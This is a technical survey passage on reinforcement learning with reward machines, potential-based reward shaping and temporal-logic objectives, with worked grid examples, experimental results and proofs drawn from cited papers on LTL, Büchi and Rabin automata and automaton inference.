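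The other test was a wildfire on a grid of nine cells, with a reward of 100 for each cell that never burned for more than two turns in a row. Doing nothing earned 263 on average. The PROST configurations exceeded the 512 MB memory limit without shaping and earned between 617 and 637 with it. Shaping also improved a simpler planner's result from 423 to 527.

### Reward machines

A learning agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, but it can still know how its reward works, because somebody had to program the reward function. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed showing this program to the agent in the form of a reward machine. In the definition from their longer 2020 paper, a reward machine has:

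- a finite set of states $U$, with a starting state $u_0$;
- a set of terminal states $F$, which end the episode, whether in success or failure;
- a state-transition function $\delta_u$, which gives the next state for each state and symbol;
- a reward output $\delta_r$, which gives each state $u$ its own reward function $r(s,a,s')$.

In a *simple* reward machine, $\delta_r(u, \sigma)$ is a number that depends on the state $u$ and the symbol $\sigma$. The coffee machine is simple because it outputs 1 for {office} in $u_1$ and 0 for everything else. Adding a small penalty when a robot uses force requires the general form, because the penalty depends on the action as well as the symbol.

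*LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) shows how to build these machines from a list of formulas, each with its own reward, so that designers don't have to draw them by hand. Each formula is translated into an automaton, and all the automata run side by side. At every step, the agent receives the reward of each formula whose automaton is in an accepting state. Three automata with three, four and five states combine into a machine with at most 60 states. The same construction works for regular expressions and any other language that software can translate into finite automata. Designers have to specify in the formula when the reward stops. "Eventually (coffee and eventually office)" stays true after the delivery, so if the episode continued, the agent would receive the reward again at every step. Camacho and colleagues add a clause to the coffee formula to prevent this.

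A reward machine written this way represents the task's reward but leaves it just as sparse. Bahrpeyma compares twelve families of methods and separates additive shaping, which adds a signal to the task reward, from methods that replace the reward and from guidance that works alongside it. Toro Icarte and colleagues use the same machine in four ways, only one of which is additive shaping in this sense. The most basic of the four extends the state, so the agent learns over product states $(s,u)$.

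### Learning from automaton states the agent is not in

The second use is called counterfactual experiences for reward machines, or CRM. Suppose the agent in the coffee example skips the coffee and moves down twice into the office. Its last move, down from (4, 5) in state $u_0$, earns nothing. But the agent knows the symbol was {office}, so it can use the reward machine to work out that the same move in state $u_1$ would have earned 1 and completed the task. CRM gives both experiences to Q-learning. The table therefore gains an entry for moving down from (4, 5) with coffee before the agent has ever fetched coffee.

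In general, after each step from $s$ to $s'$, CRM makes one update for every non-terminal automaton state $\bar{u}$:

$$Q(s,\bar{u},a) \leftarrow Q(s,\bar{u},a) + \alpha\left[\bar{r} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',\bar{u}',a') - Q(s,\bar{u},a)\right]$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\bar{u}'$ are the reward and next state that the machine would have produced from $\bar{u}$. If $\bar{u}'$ is terminal, the term with the maximum drops out. These invented experiences are as reliable as real ones, because the grid behaves in the same way whatever the automaton state is. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this to extend Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof to CRM. CRM adds nothing to the reward, so it cannot change which policy is best. The 2018 version, QRM, keeps a separate table for each automaton state and makes identical updates.

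### Splitting the task into options

The third use, hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), breaks the task into smaller ones and learns an option for each. An option is a policy that runs until some condition ends it. Each option covers one transition between automaton states, such as "get from $u_0$ to $u_1$", and a higher-level policy chooses which option to run next. If the agent has to deliver coffee and mail, for example, the higher-level policy can learn to fetch the closer one first.

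Each option trains on the task's reward plus a bonus $r^+$ when the automaton makes the intended transition, or an adjustment $r^-$ when it makes a different one. In the grid experiments, $r^+$ was 1 and $r^-$ was 0. The bonus is an intrinsic reward taken directly from the automaton, and it is not potential-based.

An option collects its bonus sooner by taking the shortest route to its own event, regardless of what comes next, so HRM can settle on a worse policy than plain Q-learning would eventually find, even with a table. Suppose one coffee machine is 2 steps from the agent and 12 from the office, and another is 4 steps from the agent and 5 from the office. The option for fetching coffee goes to the nearer machine, so the delivery takes 14 steps instead of 9.

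### Value iteration over the automaton

The fourth use is shaping. Camacho and colleagues introduced the algorithm in 2019, and Toro Icarte and colleagues repeat it. The algorithm treats the reward machine itself as a small MDP whose states are the automaton states and whose actions are the symbols, as if the agent could make any event happen in one step by choosing it. Choosing a symbol always produces the transition and reward that the machine assigns to it.

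Value iteration then finds the value of each state in this small MDP:

1. Set $v(u) = 0$ for every state.
2. For each non-terminal state, replace $v(u)$ with $\max_{\sigma}\left[\delta_r(u,\sigma) + \gamma\, v(\delta_u(u,\sigma))\right]$.
3. Repeat step 2 until no value changes.
4. Set the potential to $\Phi(s,u) = -v(u)$ for every environment state $s$.

The method works only for simple reward machines because the small MDP has no squares or actions for a more detailed reward to depend on.

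In the version of the coffee task where stepping on a decoration ends the episode in failure, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the first pass through the states sets $v(u_1) = 1$ because {office} earns 1 immediately. If the algorithm updates $u_0$ before $u_1$, $v(u_0)$ is still 0 after this pass. The second pass sets $v(u_0) = 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, and the third changes nothing. The potentials are $-0.9$ in $u_0$, $-1$ in $u_1$ and 0 in both terminal states.

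The minus sign is surprising because the ideal potential is the optimal value, with a plus sign. Both papers say that the negation encourages the agent to move towards completion. The table shows the added reward $\gamma\Phi(u') - \Phi(u)$ on each transition under both sign conventions.

| Transition | Task reward | Added reward, $\Phi = -v$ | Added reward, $\Phi = +v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet, nothing happens | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
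| Agent picks up coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No coffee yet, agent breaks a decoration | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Has coffee, nothing happens | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Has coffee, agent reaches the office | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Has coffee, agent breaks a decoration | 0 | 1 | −1 |

With the published sign, picking up the coffee earns nothing, which is less than the 0.09 for waiting. The benefit comes afterwards, when each uneventful step earns 0.1 instead of 0.09 and the delivery earns 2 in total. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that breaking a decoration also earns a large reward. They explain that they cannot give failure and success different potentials because the theorem requires all terminal states to have the same potential.

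The best policy does not change, because every behaviour gains the same 0.9. The four-step delivery earns 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 2, for a discounted total of 1.629, up from 0.729. Wandering forever without coffee earns $0.09/(1-0.9) = 0.9$, and breaking a decoration on the first step earns 0.9 and then nothing.

But the sign can affect learning speed. An agent that starts with a table of zeros and steps on a decoration early will keep returning to it until it learns that other actions are worth at least as much. With the plus sign, the same agent would at first avoid decorations and move around instead of waiting.

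### Experiments with reward machines

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared the methods on two grids. The office grid had four tasks, such as delivering mail or visiting A, B, C and D in order. The other grid, modelled on the game Minecraft, had ten tasks, such as collecting wood and iron and then using a factory to make a bridge. CRM learned optimal policies for all four office tasks, and learned them much faster than Q-learning over product states. HRM was faster still at the start but settled on worse policies. In the Minecraft grid, where rewards are sparser, Q-learning on its own performed very poorly. Shaping helped Q-learning and CRM on both grids, but it made HRM worse in the office and didn't help it in Minecraft. The researchers are not sure why.

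Shaping also added little computing time. For a single office task, Q-learning took 2.5 seconds without shaping and 3.3 seconds with it. CRM and HRM, which make many updates per step, took 11.9 and 16.1 seconds.

The results were worse in continuous environments. In the water world, the agent steers a ball around a box and has to touch other moving balls in a given order of colours. Position and velocity are continuous, so a neural network replaces the table. When the agent trained on ten tasks at once, shaping lowered the performance of every method. Camacho and colleagues' 2019 experiments, with 30 runs in each of the same three environments, had similar results. Adding shaping to QRM greatly improved performance on both grids but did not improve it in the water world, which they call counterintuitive.

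The starting values may be part of the explanation. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' grid experiments, every Q-value started at 2. By Wiewiora's equivalence, shaping the coffee task with $-v$ has the same effect as starting an unshaped agent's table at $2 - 0.9 = 1.1$ before the coffee and $2 - 1 = 1$ after it. A delivery is never worth more than 1, so the shaped agent starts with more accurate estimates and spends less time correcting them. A neural network usually starts with outputs near zero. Shaping would then resemble starting at $-0.9$ and $-1$, lower than the value of any policy in this task, and an agent with such low estimates tends to repeat the first actions it tries. However, the equivalence is exact only for tables, and neither paper tests this explanation.

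The last environment was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that learns how much force to apply to each of six joints. In one task, the robot received a reward of 1,000 for every lap between two points, and each episode lasted 1,000 steps. By the end of training, it completed about 9 laps per episode with CRM and about 6 with HRM. With HRM, the robot ran at full speed towards each point and overshot it, while with CRM it learned to slow down in time to turn. The baseline, DDPG, a standard method for continuous actions, was still no better than random after 30 million steps and more than three days of training.

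The other task was to run past four markers to a fifth, with a reward of 1,000 only at the end. HRM did best, reaching the end in under 90 steps, because it earned a bonus at each marker and running at full speed was the right strategy. CRM reached the end in about 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable. Imagining other automaton states doesn't help if the agent never reaches the fifth marker, the only place where any of them would earn the large reward. Shaping gave no benefit on HalfCheetah either.

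### Distance to the next event

Value iteration over the automaton counts every transition as one step, so $v(u_0)$ is 0.9 whether the coffee machine is one square away or a hundred. Until the agent reaches the machine, every move earns 0.09, regardless of direction. Such a potential can signal that an event was useful but cannot help the agent find it.

Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives*, fill this gap with symbolic automata. In an ordinary automaton, a transition depends on a symbol that is either present or absent. In a symbolic automaton, it depends on a condition on numerical variables, such as $x \geq 4$ and $y \geq 4$. The method can therefore measure how far the agent is from meeting the condition. The potential of a product state has two parts:

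$$\Phi(s,q) = \min_{q'}\left[\text{distance from } s \text{ to the condition for } q \to q' \;+\; \text{distance from there to the end of the task}\right]$$

The minimum covers the transitions out of automaton state $q$, with some exclusions, such as staying in the same state. The second part sums the distances between regions that satisfy successive conditions along the shortest sequence to an accepting state. Since $\Phi$ is a distance here, progress lowers it, and the added reward is $\Phi(s,q) - \Phi(s',q')$.

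On the coffee grid, the agent starts at (4, 6), the machine is at (3, 6) and the office is at (4, 4). The machine is 1 horizontal or vertical move from the agent and the office is 3 moves from the machine, so the potential is 4. It falls to 3, 2, 1 and 0 along the route from the earlier example, and each step earns 1. If the agent goes down first, it is 2 moves from the machine, the potential rises to 5 and the step earns $-1$. The agent gets useful feedback on its first move, but the designer has to supply the location of each event, which a labelling function based on pixels might not provide.

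Balakrishnan and colleagues compared this potential with a reward for success only, and with a 2020 potential from Lavaei and colleagues that uses only the automaton and counts the remaining transitions. They ran each method five times. In all the grids, one move in ten slipped in a neighbouring direction.

- **One region to reach, 6 by 6 grid.** The distance potential was the fastest to reach a success rate of 100 percent. The automaton-only potential did exactly as well as the sparse reward, because the only informative transition was the last one.
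- **Three regions in order, 25 by 25 grid.** Neither the sparse reward nor the automaton-only potential led to any useful learning in 50,000 rounds of training. The agent with the distance potential learned to complete the sequence relatively quickly.
- **Two alternative routes, 16 by 16 grid.** The agent could visit A, B and then D, or C and then D. The route through C needs fewer transitions, but walls made it much longer. The automaton-only potential gave a reward for reaching C and none for reaching A, so agents kept trying for C and rarely finished. The sparse reward did surprisingly well, since it favoured neither route.

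The distance potential also did well on the third grid, even though it doesn't account for walls, because it gave the two routes about equal value. With walls in other places, it could mislead agents as counting transitions did here.

Balakrishnan and colleagues' proof that the added rewards leave the best policy unchanged also has a gap. It relies on the 1999 invariance theorem, but their reward formula does not reset the potential when time runs out. The added rewards in an episode sum to $\Phi(s_0,q_0) - \Phi(s_N,q_N)$, so an agent that fails near the goal receives more than one that fails far away. On a slippery grid, a policy could in principle earn more reward by succeeding slightly less often but ending its failed attempts closer to the goal. Grześ's correction, which sets the final potential to zero, would fix this.

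### Tasks that need counting

None of these methods can count without an upper limit, because finite automata cannot. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) removes this restriction by adding counters. Its example task takes place on a grid with letters on some squares. The agent can see the letter A $N$ times before a B replaces it, and must then visit the B once and the letter C exactly $N$ times. $N$ varies from episode to episode and has no upper limit, so no reward machine can express the task.

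A counting reward automaton needs only two non-terminal states and one counter. Each transition depends on the current state, the symbol and whether each counter is zero, and it can add to or subtract from the counters. For $N = 2$, the machine works as follows:

| Symbol | State afterwards | Counter | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | $u_0$ | 1 | 0 |
| {A} | $u_0$ | 2 | 0 |
| {B} | $u_1$ | 2 | 0 |
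| {C} | $u_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| {C} | terminal | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary reward machine is the special case in which no transition changes a counter. Two counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so a reward machine with two counters can represent any reward a program could compute from the history.

The agent's policy needs both the counters and the automaton state as input. Bester and colleagues limit the length of an episode, which caps the counters and keeps the number of combinations finite. With such a limit, an ordinary reward machine could do the same job by using a separate state for each count. If $N$ is at most 50, it would need about a hundred states instead of two. So in practice, the counters mainly make the machine easier to write. They don't reduce the number of situations the agent has to learn about, and the reward in this example is as sparse as before, with a single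 1 after the last C.

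## Tasks that must be repeated forever, 2014 to 2026

The coffee task ends when the agent reaches the office, but a patrol robot might have to keep visiting A and B forever without ever entering C. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express this task because its formulas describe infinite traces, whereas LTLf formulas describe finite ones. The formula is "always eventually A, and always eventually B, and always not C". "Always eventually A" means that at every step another visit to A lies ahead, so the agent visits A infinitely often. No finite trace can prove that the agent has succeeded, because it must keep visiting A and B forever, though a single visit to C proves that it has failed.

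An infinite trace has no last symbol, so an automaton needs a different rule for accepting it. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite trace if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. A generalized Büchi automaton has several sets of accepting states and has to visit each set infinitely often. Four states are enough for the patrol task:

- $u_A$, when the agent is at A;
- $u_B$, when it is at B;
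- $u_0$, when it is at neither;
- $u_C$, which the automaton enters on C and never leaves.

The accepting sets are $\{u_A\}$ and $\{u_B\}$.

Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every LTL formula. The usual exception is "eventually always yellow", which requires the agent to stay in a yellow zone forever from some point on. Rabin automata and limit-deterministic Büchi automata can both express it. A Rabin automaton has pairs of sets $(G, B)$ and accepts a trace if, for at least one pair, the trace visits $G$ infinitely often and $B$ only finitely often. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton relies on a guess by the agent. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) gives an example in which the agent has an extra action, a jump, which it should take once it expects to stay in yellow forever. If it leaves yellow after the jump,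 the automaton moves permanently to a failure state.

### Rewards from a Rabin automaton

In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) took the reward directly from the Rabin condition. Their agent learns over product states and, for a given Rabin pair, receives a positive reward in the $G$ states and a negative one in the $B$ states. They trained one policy per pair and then checked which policies satisfied the formula. According to their main theorem, if any policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, this procedure finds one, as long as the penalty is large enough and the discount factor close enough to 1.

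Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the theorem is false. Their counterexample is a grid of four cells:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | Start | X |
| **Bottom** | Y | Danger |

The agent can rest, which keeps it in its cell, or go, which moves it to the other cell in its row with probability $p$ and to the other cell in its column with probability $1-p$. The task is to settle forever in X or forever in Y without entering Danger. The solution is to go once and then rest, which succeeds with probability 1 because both possible destinations are good.

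The Rabin automaton has one pair for X and one for Y. An agent training on the pair for X earns a reward on every step in X and pays a penalty on every step in Start or Y. Suppose $p = 1/2$ and the agent lands in Y. Resting there would complete the task, but the agent would pay the penalty forever. If it goes again, it has an even chance of returning to Start, where it can try again, and an even chance of entering Danger, where the automaton is stuck and the rewards are zero from then on. Going again therefore earns more in the long run. The agent's chance $P$ of ending up in X satisfies

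$$P = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\,P$$

so $P = 2/3$. The policy with the most reward fails a task that it could complete every time in one attempt out of three. For other values of $p$, its success rate is $1/(2-p)$ with the pair for X and $1/(1+p)$ with the pair for Y. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it makes resting in the "wrong" good cell even worse.

The problem is choosing the pair before the agent knows whether it will reach X or Y. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) keeps Rabin automata but adds the index of the current pair to the state, which increases the number of states only linearly. Hahn and colleagues instead switched to limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which let the agent wait until it reaches X or Y before it jumps.

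Hahn and colleagues also changed the reward. Whenever the automaton makes an accepting transition, the run stops with a small probability $1-\zeta$, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if it stops. Otherwise, the run continues without a reward. The reward is not discounted. An agent that makes accepting transitions forever is certain to get it, however far apart they are. An agent that makes $k$ of them and then fails gets it with probability $1-\zeta^k$. For $k = 20$, this is about 18 percent with $\zeta = 0.99$ and almost 100 percent with $\zeta = 0.5$. Hahn and colleagues prove that for every $\zeta$ above some threshold, a policy that maximizes the chance of this reward also maximizes the chance of satisfying the formula.

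The threshold depends on the environment, so a designer doesn't know it in advance. If some policy can satisfy the formula with certainty, any $\zeta$ between 0 and 1 works in theory, but Q-learning may still need a high value. Hahn and colleagues tested this on a model with two routes, one that has many accepting transitions but ends in failure, and another that has none until it succeeds at the end. With $\zeta$ near zero, Q-learning rated the routes as equally good. Its estimate for the failing route fell to the true value of 0 only at $\zeta = 0.9999$.

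A higher $\zeta$ makes the reward sparser. At 0.99, the agent makes 100 accepting transitions on average before it receives a reward, and at 0.9999 it makes 10,000. Hahn, Perez and colleagues acknowledge in their follow-up, *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020), that the rewards come very late and that training needs long episodes.

### The accepting frontier

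Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2018) reward the agent more often in *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their method keeps a list, called the accepting frontier, of the accepting sets the agent still has to visit in the current round. When the automaton enters a set on the list, the agent gets a reward and the method removes that set. When the agent visits the last set on the list, a new round starts with every set except that one.

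In the patrol task, with a reward of 1 per visit, this works as follows:

| Symbol | Still to visit | Reward | Still to visit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| {} | A, B | 0 | A, B |
| {A} | A, B | 1 | B |
| {A} | B | 0 | B |
| {} | B | 0 | B |
| {B} | B | 1 | A |
| {B} | A | 0 | A |
| {A} | A | 1 | B |

The agent gets no reward for staying at A or B after the first step, so it has to alternate between them to keep earning it. A first-visit bonus, given once per symbol per episode, would run out after one A and one B.

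Hasanbeig and colleagues tested their agent on the patrol task, using a 5-by-5 grid from Sadigh and colleagues' paper. After 50 iterations, the agent produced the same trajectories as the Rabin method did after 600. The methods also use different automata and learning algorithms, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the frontier.

The policy needs access to the frontier, which serves as memory. Suppose the agent is on an empty square between A and B. The four-state automaton is in $u_0$ whether the agent has just come from A or from B, but the agent should turn left in one case and right in the other. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2019), which presents a later version of the method, includes a proposition that the frontier depends only on the current automaton state. The proposition is false for this automaton. It holds only if the automaton's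 states already record which visit is due. Otherwise, the frontier has to be part of the product state.

### Why discounting rewards fast loops

Hasanbeig and colleagues also state that the policy with the highest expected reward is the most likely to satisfy the formula, because satisfying it is the only source of reward. But the agent earns a reward at each visit, including visits before it fails, so it can earn rewards without satisfying the formula.

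Suppose that the patrol robot can travel between A and B in two ways. The long way takes 10 steps and is safe. The short cut takes 2 steps, but on each trip the robot has a 5 percent chance of slipping into C. A robot that always takes the short cut will eventually enter C, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it still earns about six times as much as a robot that goes the long way:

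| Route | Chance of satisfying the formula | Ordinary discounting | Discounting per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long way | 1 | 0.59 | 10 |
| Short cut | 0 | 3.71 | 6.55 |

A discount factor closer to 1 solves this particular problem. At $\gamma = 0.995$, the long way earns about 19.6 and the short cut about 15.9.

Raising the discount factor $\gamma$ doesn't help when the agent takes the risk only once. In an example from Voloshin and colleagues, one action always leads to a loop that visits an accepting state on every second step. The other leads with probability $\alpha$ to a loop that does so on every step, and otherwise to permanent failure. With a reward of 1 per accepting visit, the safe action is worth $1/(1-\gamma^2)$ and the risky one $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, so the risky one is worth more when $\alpha > 1/(1+\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the values are 5.26 and 6,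 and the agent accepts a 40 percent chance of failure to visit accepting states more often. Raising $\gamma$ lowers the threshold towards 1/2, so the agent makes this mistake for more values of $\alpha$. Hahn and colleagues had given a similar example for average reward, with a threshold of exactly 1/2.

Voloshin and colleagues' solution, eventual discounting, multiplies later rewards by $\gamma$ only when the agent visits an accepting state, so the time between visits no longer matters. The first visit earns 1, the second $\gamma$, the third $\gamma^2$ and so on, which gives the totals in the last column of the table. A policy that is certain to satisfy the formula always earns the maximum, $1/(1-\gamma)$.

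An agent that makes $k$ accepting visits and then fails earns $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$. This is Hahn and colleagues' probability $1-\zeta^k$ multiplied by a constant, if $\zeta = \gamma$, so the two methods rank policies in the same order. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had also adjusted both the rewards and the discount factors to get a policy that maximizes the chance of satisfaction. Voloshin and colleagues simplified the discounting and proved a bound for any given $\gamma$. The chance of satisfaction falls short of the best possible by at most

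$$2 \log(1/\gamma) \, \sup_\pi O_\pi$$

where $O_\pi$ is the average number of accepting visits that policy $\pi$ makes in the runs that fail. If no policy averages more than 5 visits before failing, $\gamma = 0.99$ guarantees a result within about 10 percentage points of the best. The bound is always finite when the environment has finitely many states and actions. In continuous environments it can be infinite, because some policies may complete any number of rounds before they fail, and no practical test can tell these apart from good ones.

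### Rewarding progress around the loop

Eventual discounting corrects the objective but leaves the reward sparse, since the agent earns nothing until it reaches an accepting state. Voloshin and colleagues address this by generating counterfactual experiences, as CRM does for reward machines. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) adds intermediate rewards. Its method, CyclER, lists every path through the automaton from the start to an accepting state, and every cycle from one accepting state to the next, leaving out needless detours. Each transition in a path or cycle of $n$ transitions earns the agent $1/n$ the first time it makes that transition. After each visit to an accepting state, the agent can earn all the rewards again.

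The method chooses the path or cycle after the fact. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, the agent has to keep visiting a red, a yellow and a green zone while avoiding a blue one. It visits red and then green before the episode ends. CyclER compares three paths through the automaton:

| Path | Reward for this episode |
|---|---|
| All three zones at once | 0 |
| Red, then yellow and green at once | 1/2 |
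| Red, then green, then yellow | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 |

It uses the path with the highest total. The other two are impossible in this environment because the zones don't overlap, but the method doesn't require that information.

These rewards are not potential-based, and an agent that completes half a round and then fails keeps the reward it has earned. That reward is less than the reward for one full round, while an agent that continues forever earns up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. The advantage of an unfinished round therefore becomes negligible as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Shah and colleagues prove that the best policy under CyclER has a near-optimal chance of satisfying the formula.

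They tested it in three continuous environments that also gave rewards or penalties unrelated to the formula, such as small bonuses for visiting certain areas. The table shows the average number of accepting visits per trial.

| Training reward | FlatWorld | Zones | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER plus the environment's reward | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Unshaped formula reward plus the environment's reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
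| Unshaped formula reward only | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |

Without shaping, the agents mostly ignored the formula and collected bonuses. In FlatWorld, they earned an average of 103 from the environment, while the CyclER agents earned 45. In Zones and Buttons, CyclER also rewarded the agent for getting closer to the next event, so those results are a weaker test of the cycle rewards alone. But two other methods that used such distances never reached an accepting state there. The designer has to choose how much weight to give the formula. In FlatWorld, CyclER agents completed no rounds at weights of 100 and 200, and about two at 300 and 400.

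### Shaping when the average reward matters

In some continuing tasks, the reward comes from the environment and a formula is only advice. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks* (Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns a reward for finding trash, which appears more often near people. The advice is "always keep the human visible". A robot that always followed it would let trash pile up elsewhere, so the best policy sometimes has to break the rule.

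Jiang and colleagues measure success by the average reward per step, which removes the preference for early rewards. Potential-based shaping still works without a discount factor. If the potential depends only on the state, the added rewards over $n$ steps sum to $\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the potential is also bounded, the average added reward per step approaches zero as $n$ grows, so no policy's average reward changes.

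Their own potential also depends on the action. It equals a constant $C$ for every state and action from which the robot can be certain of never breaking the rule, and is lower for all others. In the cleaning example, $C$ is 1 and the lower value is minus the distance to the nearest safe state. As with any potential that depends on the action, the agent has to add it back to its Q-values. Finding the safe states and actions requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not the rewards.

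They compared shaping with shielding, which forbids any action that breaks the rule. Shaping sped up learning in all three of their test environments. With perfect advice, it did no better than shielding. With imperfect advice, the shaped agent still found the best policy and learned it faster than an agent without advice, while the shielded agent could not find it.

### A limit on what any algorithm can guarantee

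Even with a correct reward, the designer doesn't necessarily know how much training is enough. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved that no algorithm is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) for most LTL formulas. A PAC algorithm must produce a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$, in every environment. The number of samples it needs can depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. They proved that this is possible only for formulas that can always be decided within a fixed number of steps, such as "A now and A on the next step".

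The explanation uses two environments that differ only in which action is the good one. The agent starts in a state with two actions. One leads to the goal with probability $p$ and the other leads to a dead end with probability $p$; otherwise the agent stays where it is. The best policy repeats the good action and reaches the goal with probability 1. But the agent cannot tell the actions apart until it has left the starting state, and the chance of this in $N$ tries is at most $1-(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is one in a billion, after a million tries there is a 99.9 percent chance that the agent has learned nothing and can only guess. For any $N$ chosen in advance, $p$ can be small enough that the agent will probably still have to guess.

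The theorem therefore covers even simple tasks. For example, "eventually (coffee and eventually office)" fails the test if the agent has unlimited time, but passes with a limit of 1,000 steps. Discounting also avoids the problem, but by changing the objective. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $p$ at one in a billion, the good action has a value of only about $10^{-8}$, so the wrong choice is still within any reasonable $\varepsilon$ of the best.

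The result concerns guarantees that hold across all environments, so an algorithm can still do well in a particular one. If the designer knows that no relevant transition has a probability below 0.01, about 300 tries give a 95 percent chance of seeing any given one. Yang and colleagues list such assumptions as one way around the theorem. Others are using formulas with a fixed time limit, accepting a confidence interval that may be useless, or replacing the formula with a discounted version.

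More recent work mostly drops the fixed number of samples and requires only that the agent reach the best policy in the limit. Le and colleagues achieved this for LTL in 2024. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), they translated an LTL task into an average-reward task with a reward machine. The learner then solves a series of discounted problems with discount factors that approach 1.

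*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) reduces the problem to reaching a target state with the highest possible probability. An algorithm that learns to do this in the limit can also learn any LTL task in the limit, because a construction like Hahn and colleagues' stopping rule converts the LTL task into a reachability task. Ordinary discounted Q-learning doesn't solve even this simpler problem. Its discounting gives a target reached at step $k$ a value of $\gamma^k$, which may lead to a fast, risky route over a slower, safer one.

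Removing the discount causes a different problem. If two neighbouring squares both have a Q-value of 1 and the agent can move back and forth between them, the Q-learning update computes each value from the other and leaves both unchanged, even if the agent never reaches the target. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) studies environments without such loops. The patrol task consists of such a loop, so it needs a more elaborate method than plain Q-learning.

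## Learning the automaton from experience, 2019 to 2026

All the methods so far start from a hand-written automaton. Without one, the agent can try to infer an automaton from its own traces. In most of this work, the agent still has the propositions and the labelling function, but it doesn't know how many automaton states the task needs, which symbols cause transitions or which transitions earn a reward.

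### An inference by hand

Suppose the agent has recorded three traces in the coffee task. The table leaves out the empty symbols, on which nothing changes.

| Trace | Rewards |
|---|---|
| {office}, {office} | 0, 0 |
| {coffee}, {office} | 0, 1 |
| {coffee}, {coffee}, {office} | 0, 0, 1 |

The first step is to build a tree with one node for each distinct prefix of a trace. Both rewards come at the end of an episode, so the two nodes that follow them can share one terminal state. Five nodes remain: the root, O (after {office}), OO (after two visits to the office), C (after {coffee}) and CC.

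This tree reproduces the three traces but predicts nothing about a fourth. The second step therefore merges nodes wherever the rewards allow it:

1. O and OO can merge with the root, because {office} earns 0 from both the root and O.
2. C cannot merge with the root, because {office} earns 1 from C and 0 from the root.
3. CC cannot merge with the root for the same reason.
4. CC can merge with C, because {office} earns 1 from both.

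Two states and a terminal state are left. They are $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_A$ of the coffee machine, with the correct transitions and rewards.

Without the unrewarded trace, C could merge with the root, leaving a one-state machine that predicts a reward for any visit to the office. In *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020) show a grid that causes this mistake because the agent can't get to the office without passing the coffee machine.

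### Learning from wrong predictions

*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) introduces JIRP, a method that automates this kind of inference. The agent starts with an arbitrary reward machine and trains on it with QRM. After each episode, JIRP compares the rewards the machine predicted with those the agent received. If they differ, the trace is a counterexample, and JIRP infers a new machine from all the counterexamples so far. With the one-state machine above, the agent would eventually visit the office without coffee and receive 0 instead of 1, and JIRP would use this trace to correct the machine.

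JIRP adds no bonus. The agent learns from the environment's reward in its current automaton state and from the machine's predicted rewards in counterfactual updates for the other states. These predictions can be wrong while the inferred machine is still incorrect.

JIRP looks for the smallest machine that fits. The exact version uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, to look for a machine with one state, then two, and so on. This problem is NP-complete, so the solver can become too slow on large instances. Merging nodes is much faster but doesn't always find the smallest machine. Xu and colleagues prove that the exact version converges to an optimal policy if episodes last at least $2^{|M|+1}(|A|+1)-1$ steps, where $|M|$ is the number of environment states and $|A|$ the number of machine states. For the coffee grid, with 108 squares and three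 machine states, that is about $2.6 \times 10^{33}$ steps. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the experiments used episodes of 100 to 1,000 steps.

In one experiment, a car had to reach a destination while stopping for exactly one time unit at intersections on ordinary roads and never on priority roads. JIRP, using the merging algorithm, found optimal policies within 100,000 steps. Q-learning with a record of which symbols had occurred still earned near-zero reward after two million steps. This was a weak baseline because the task depends on the order of events, which that record doesn't include.

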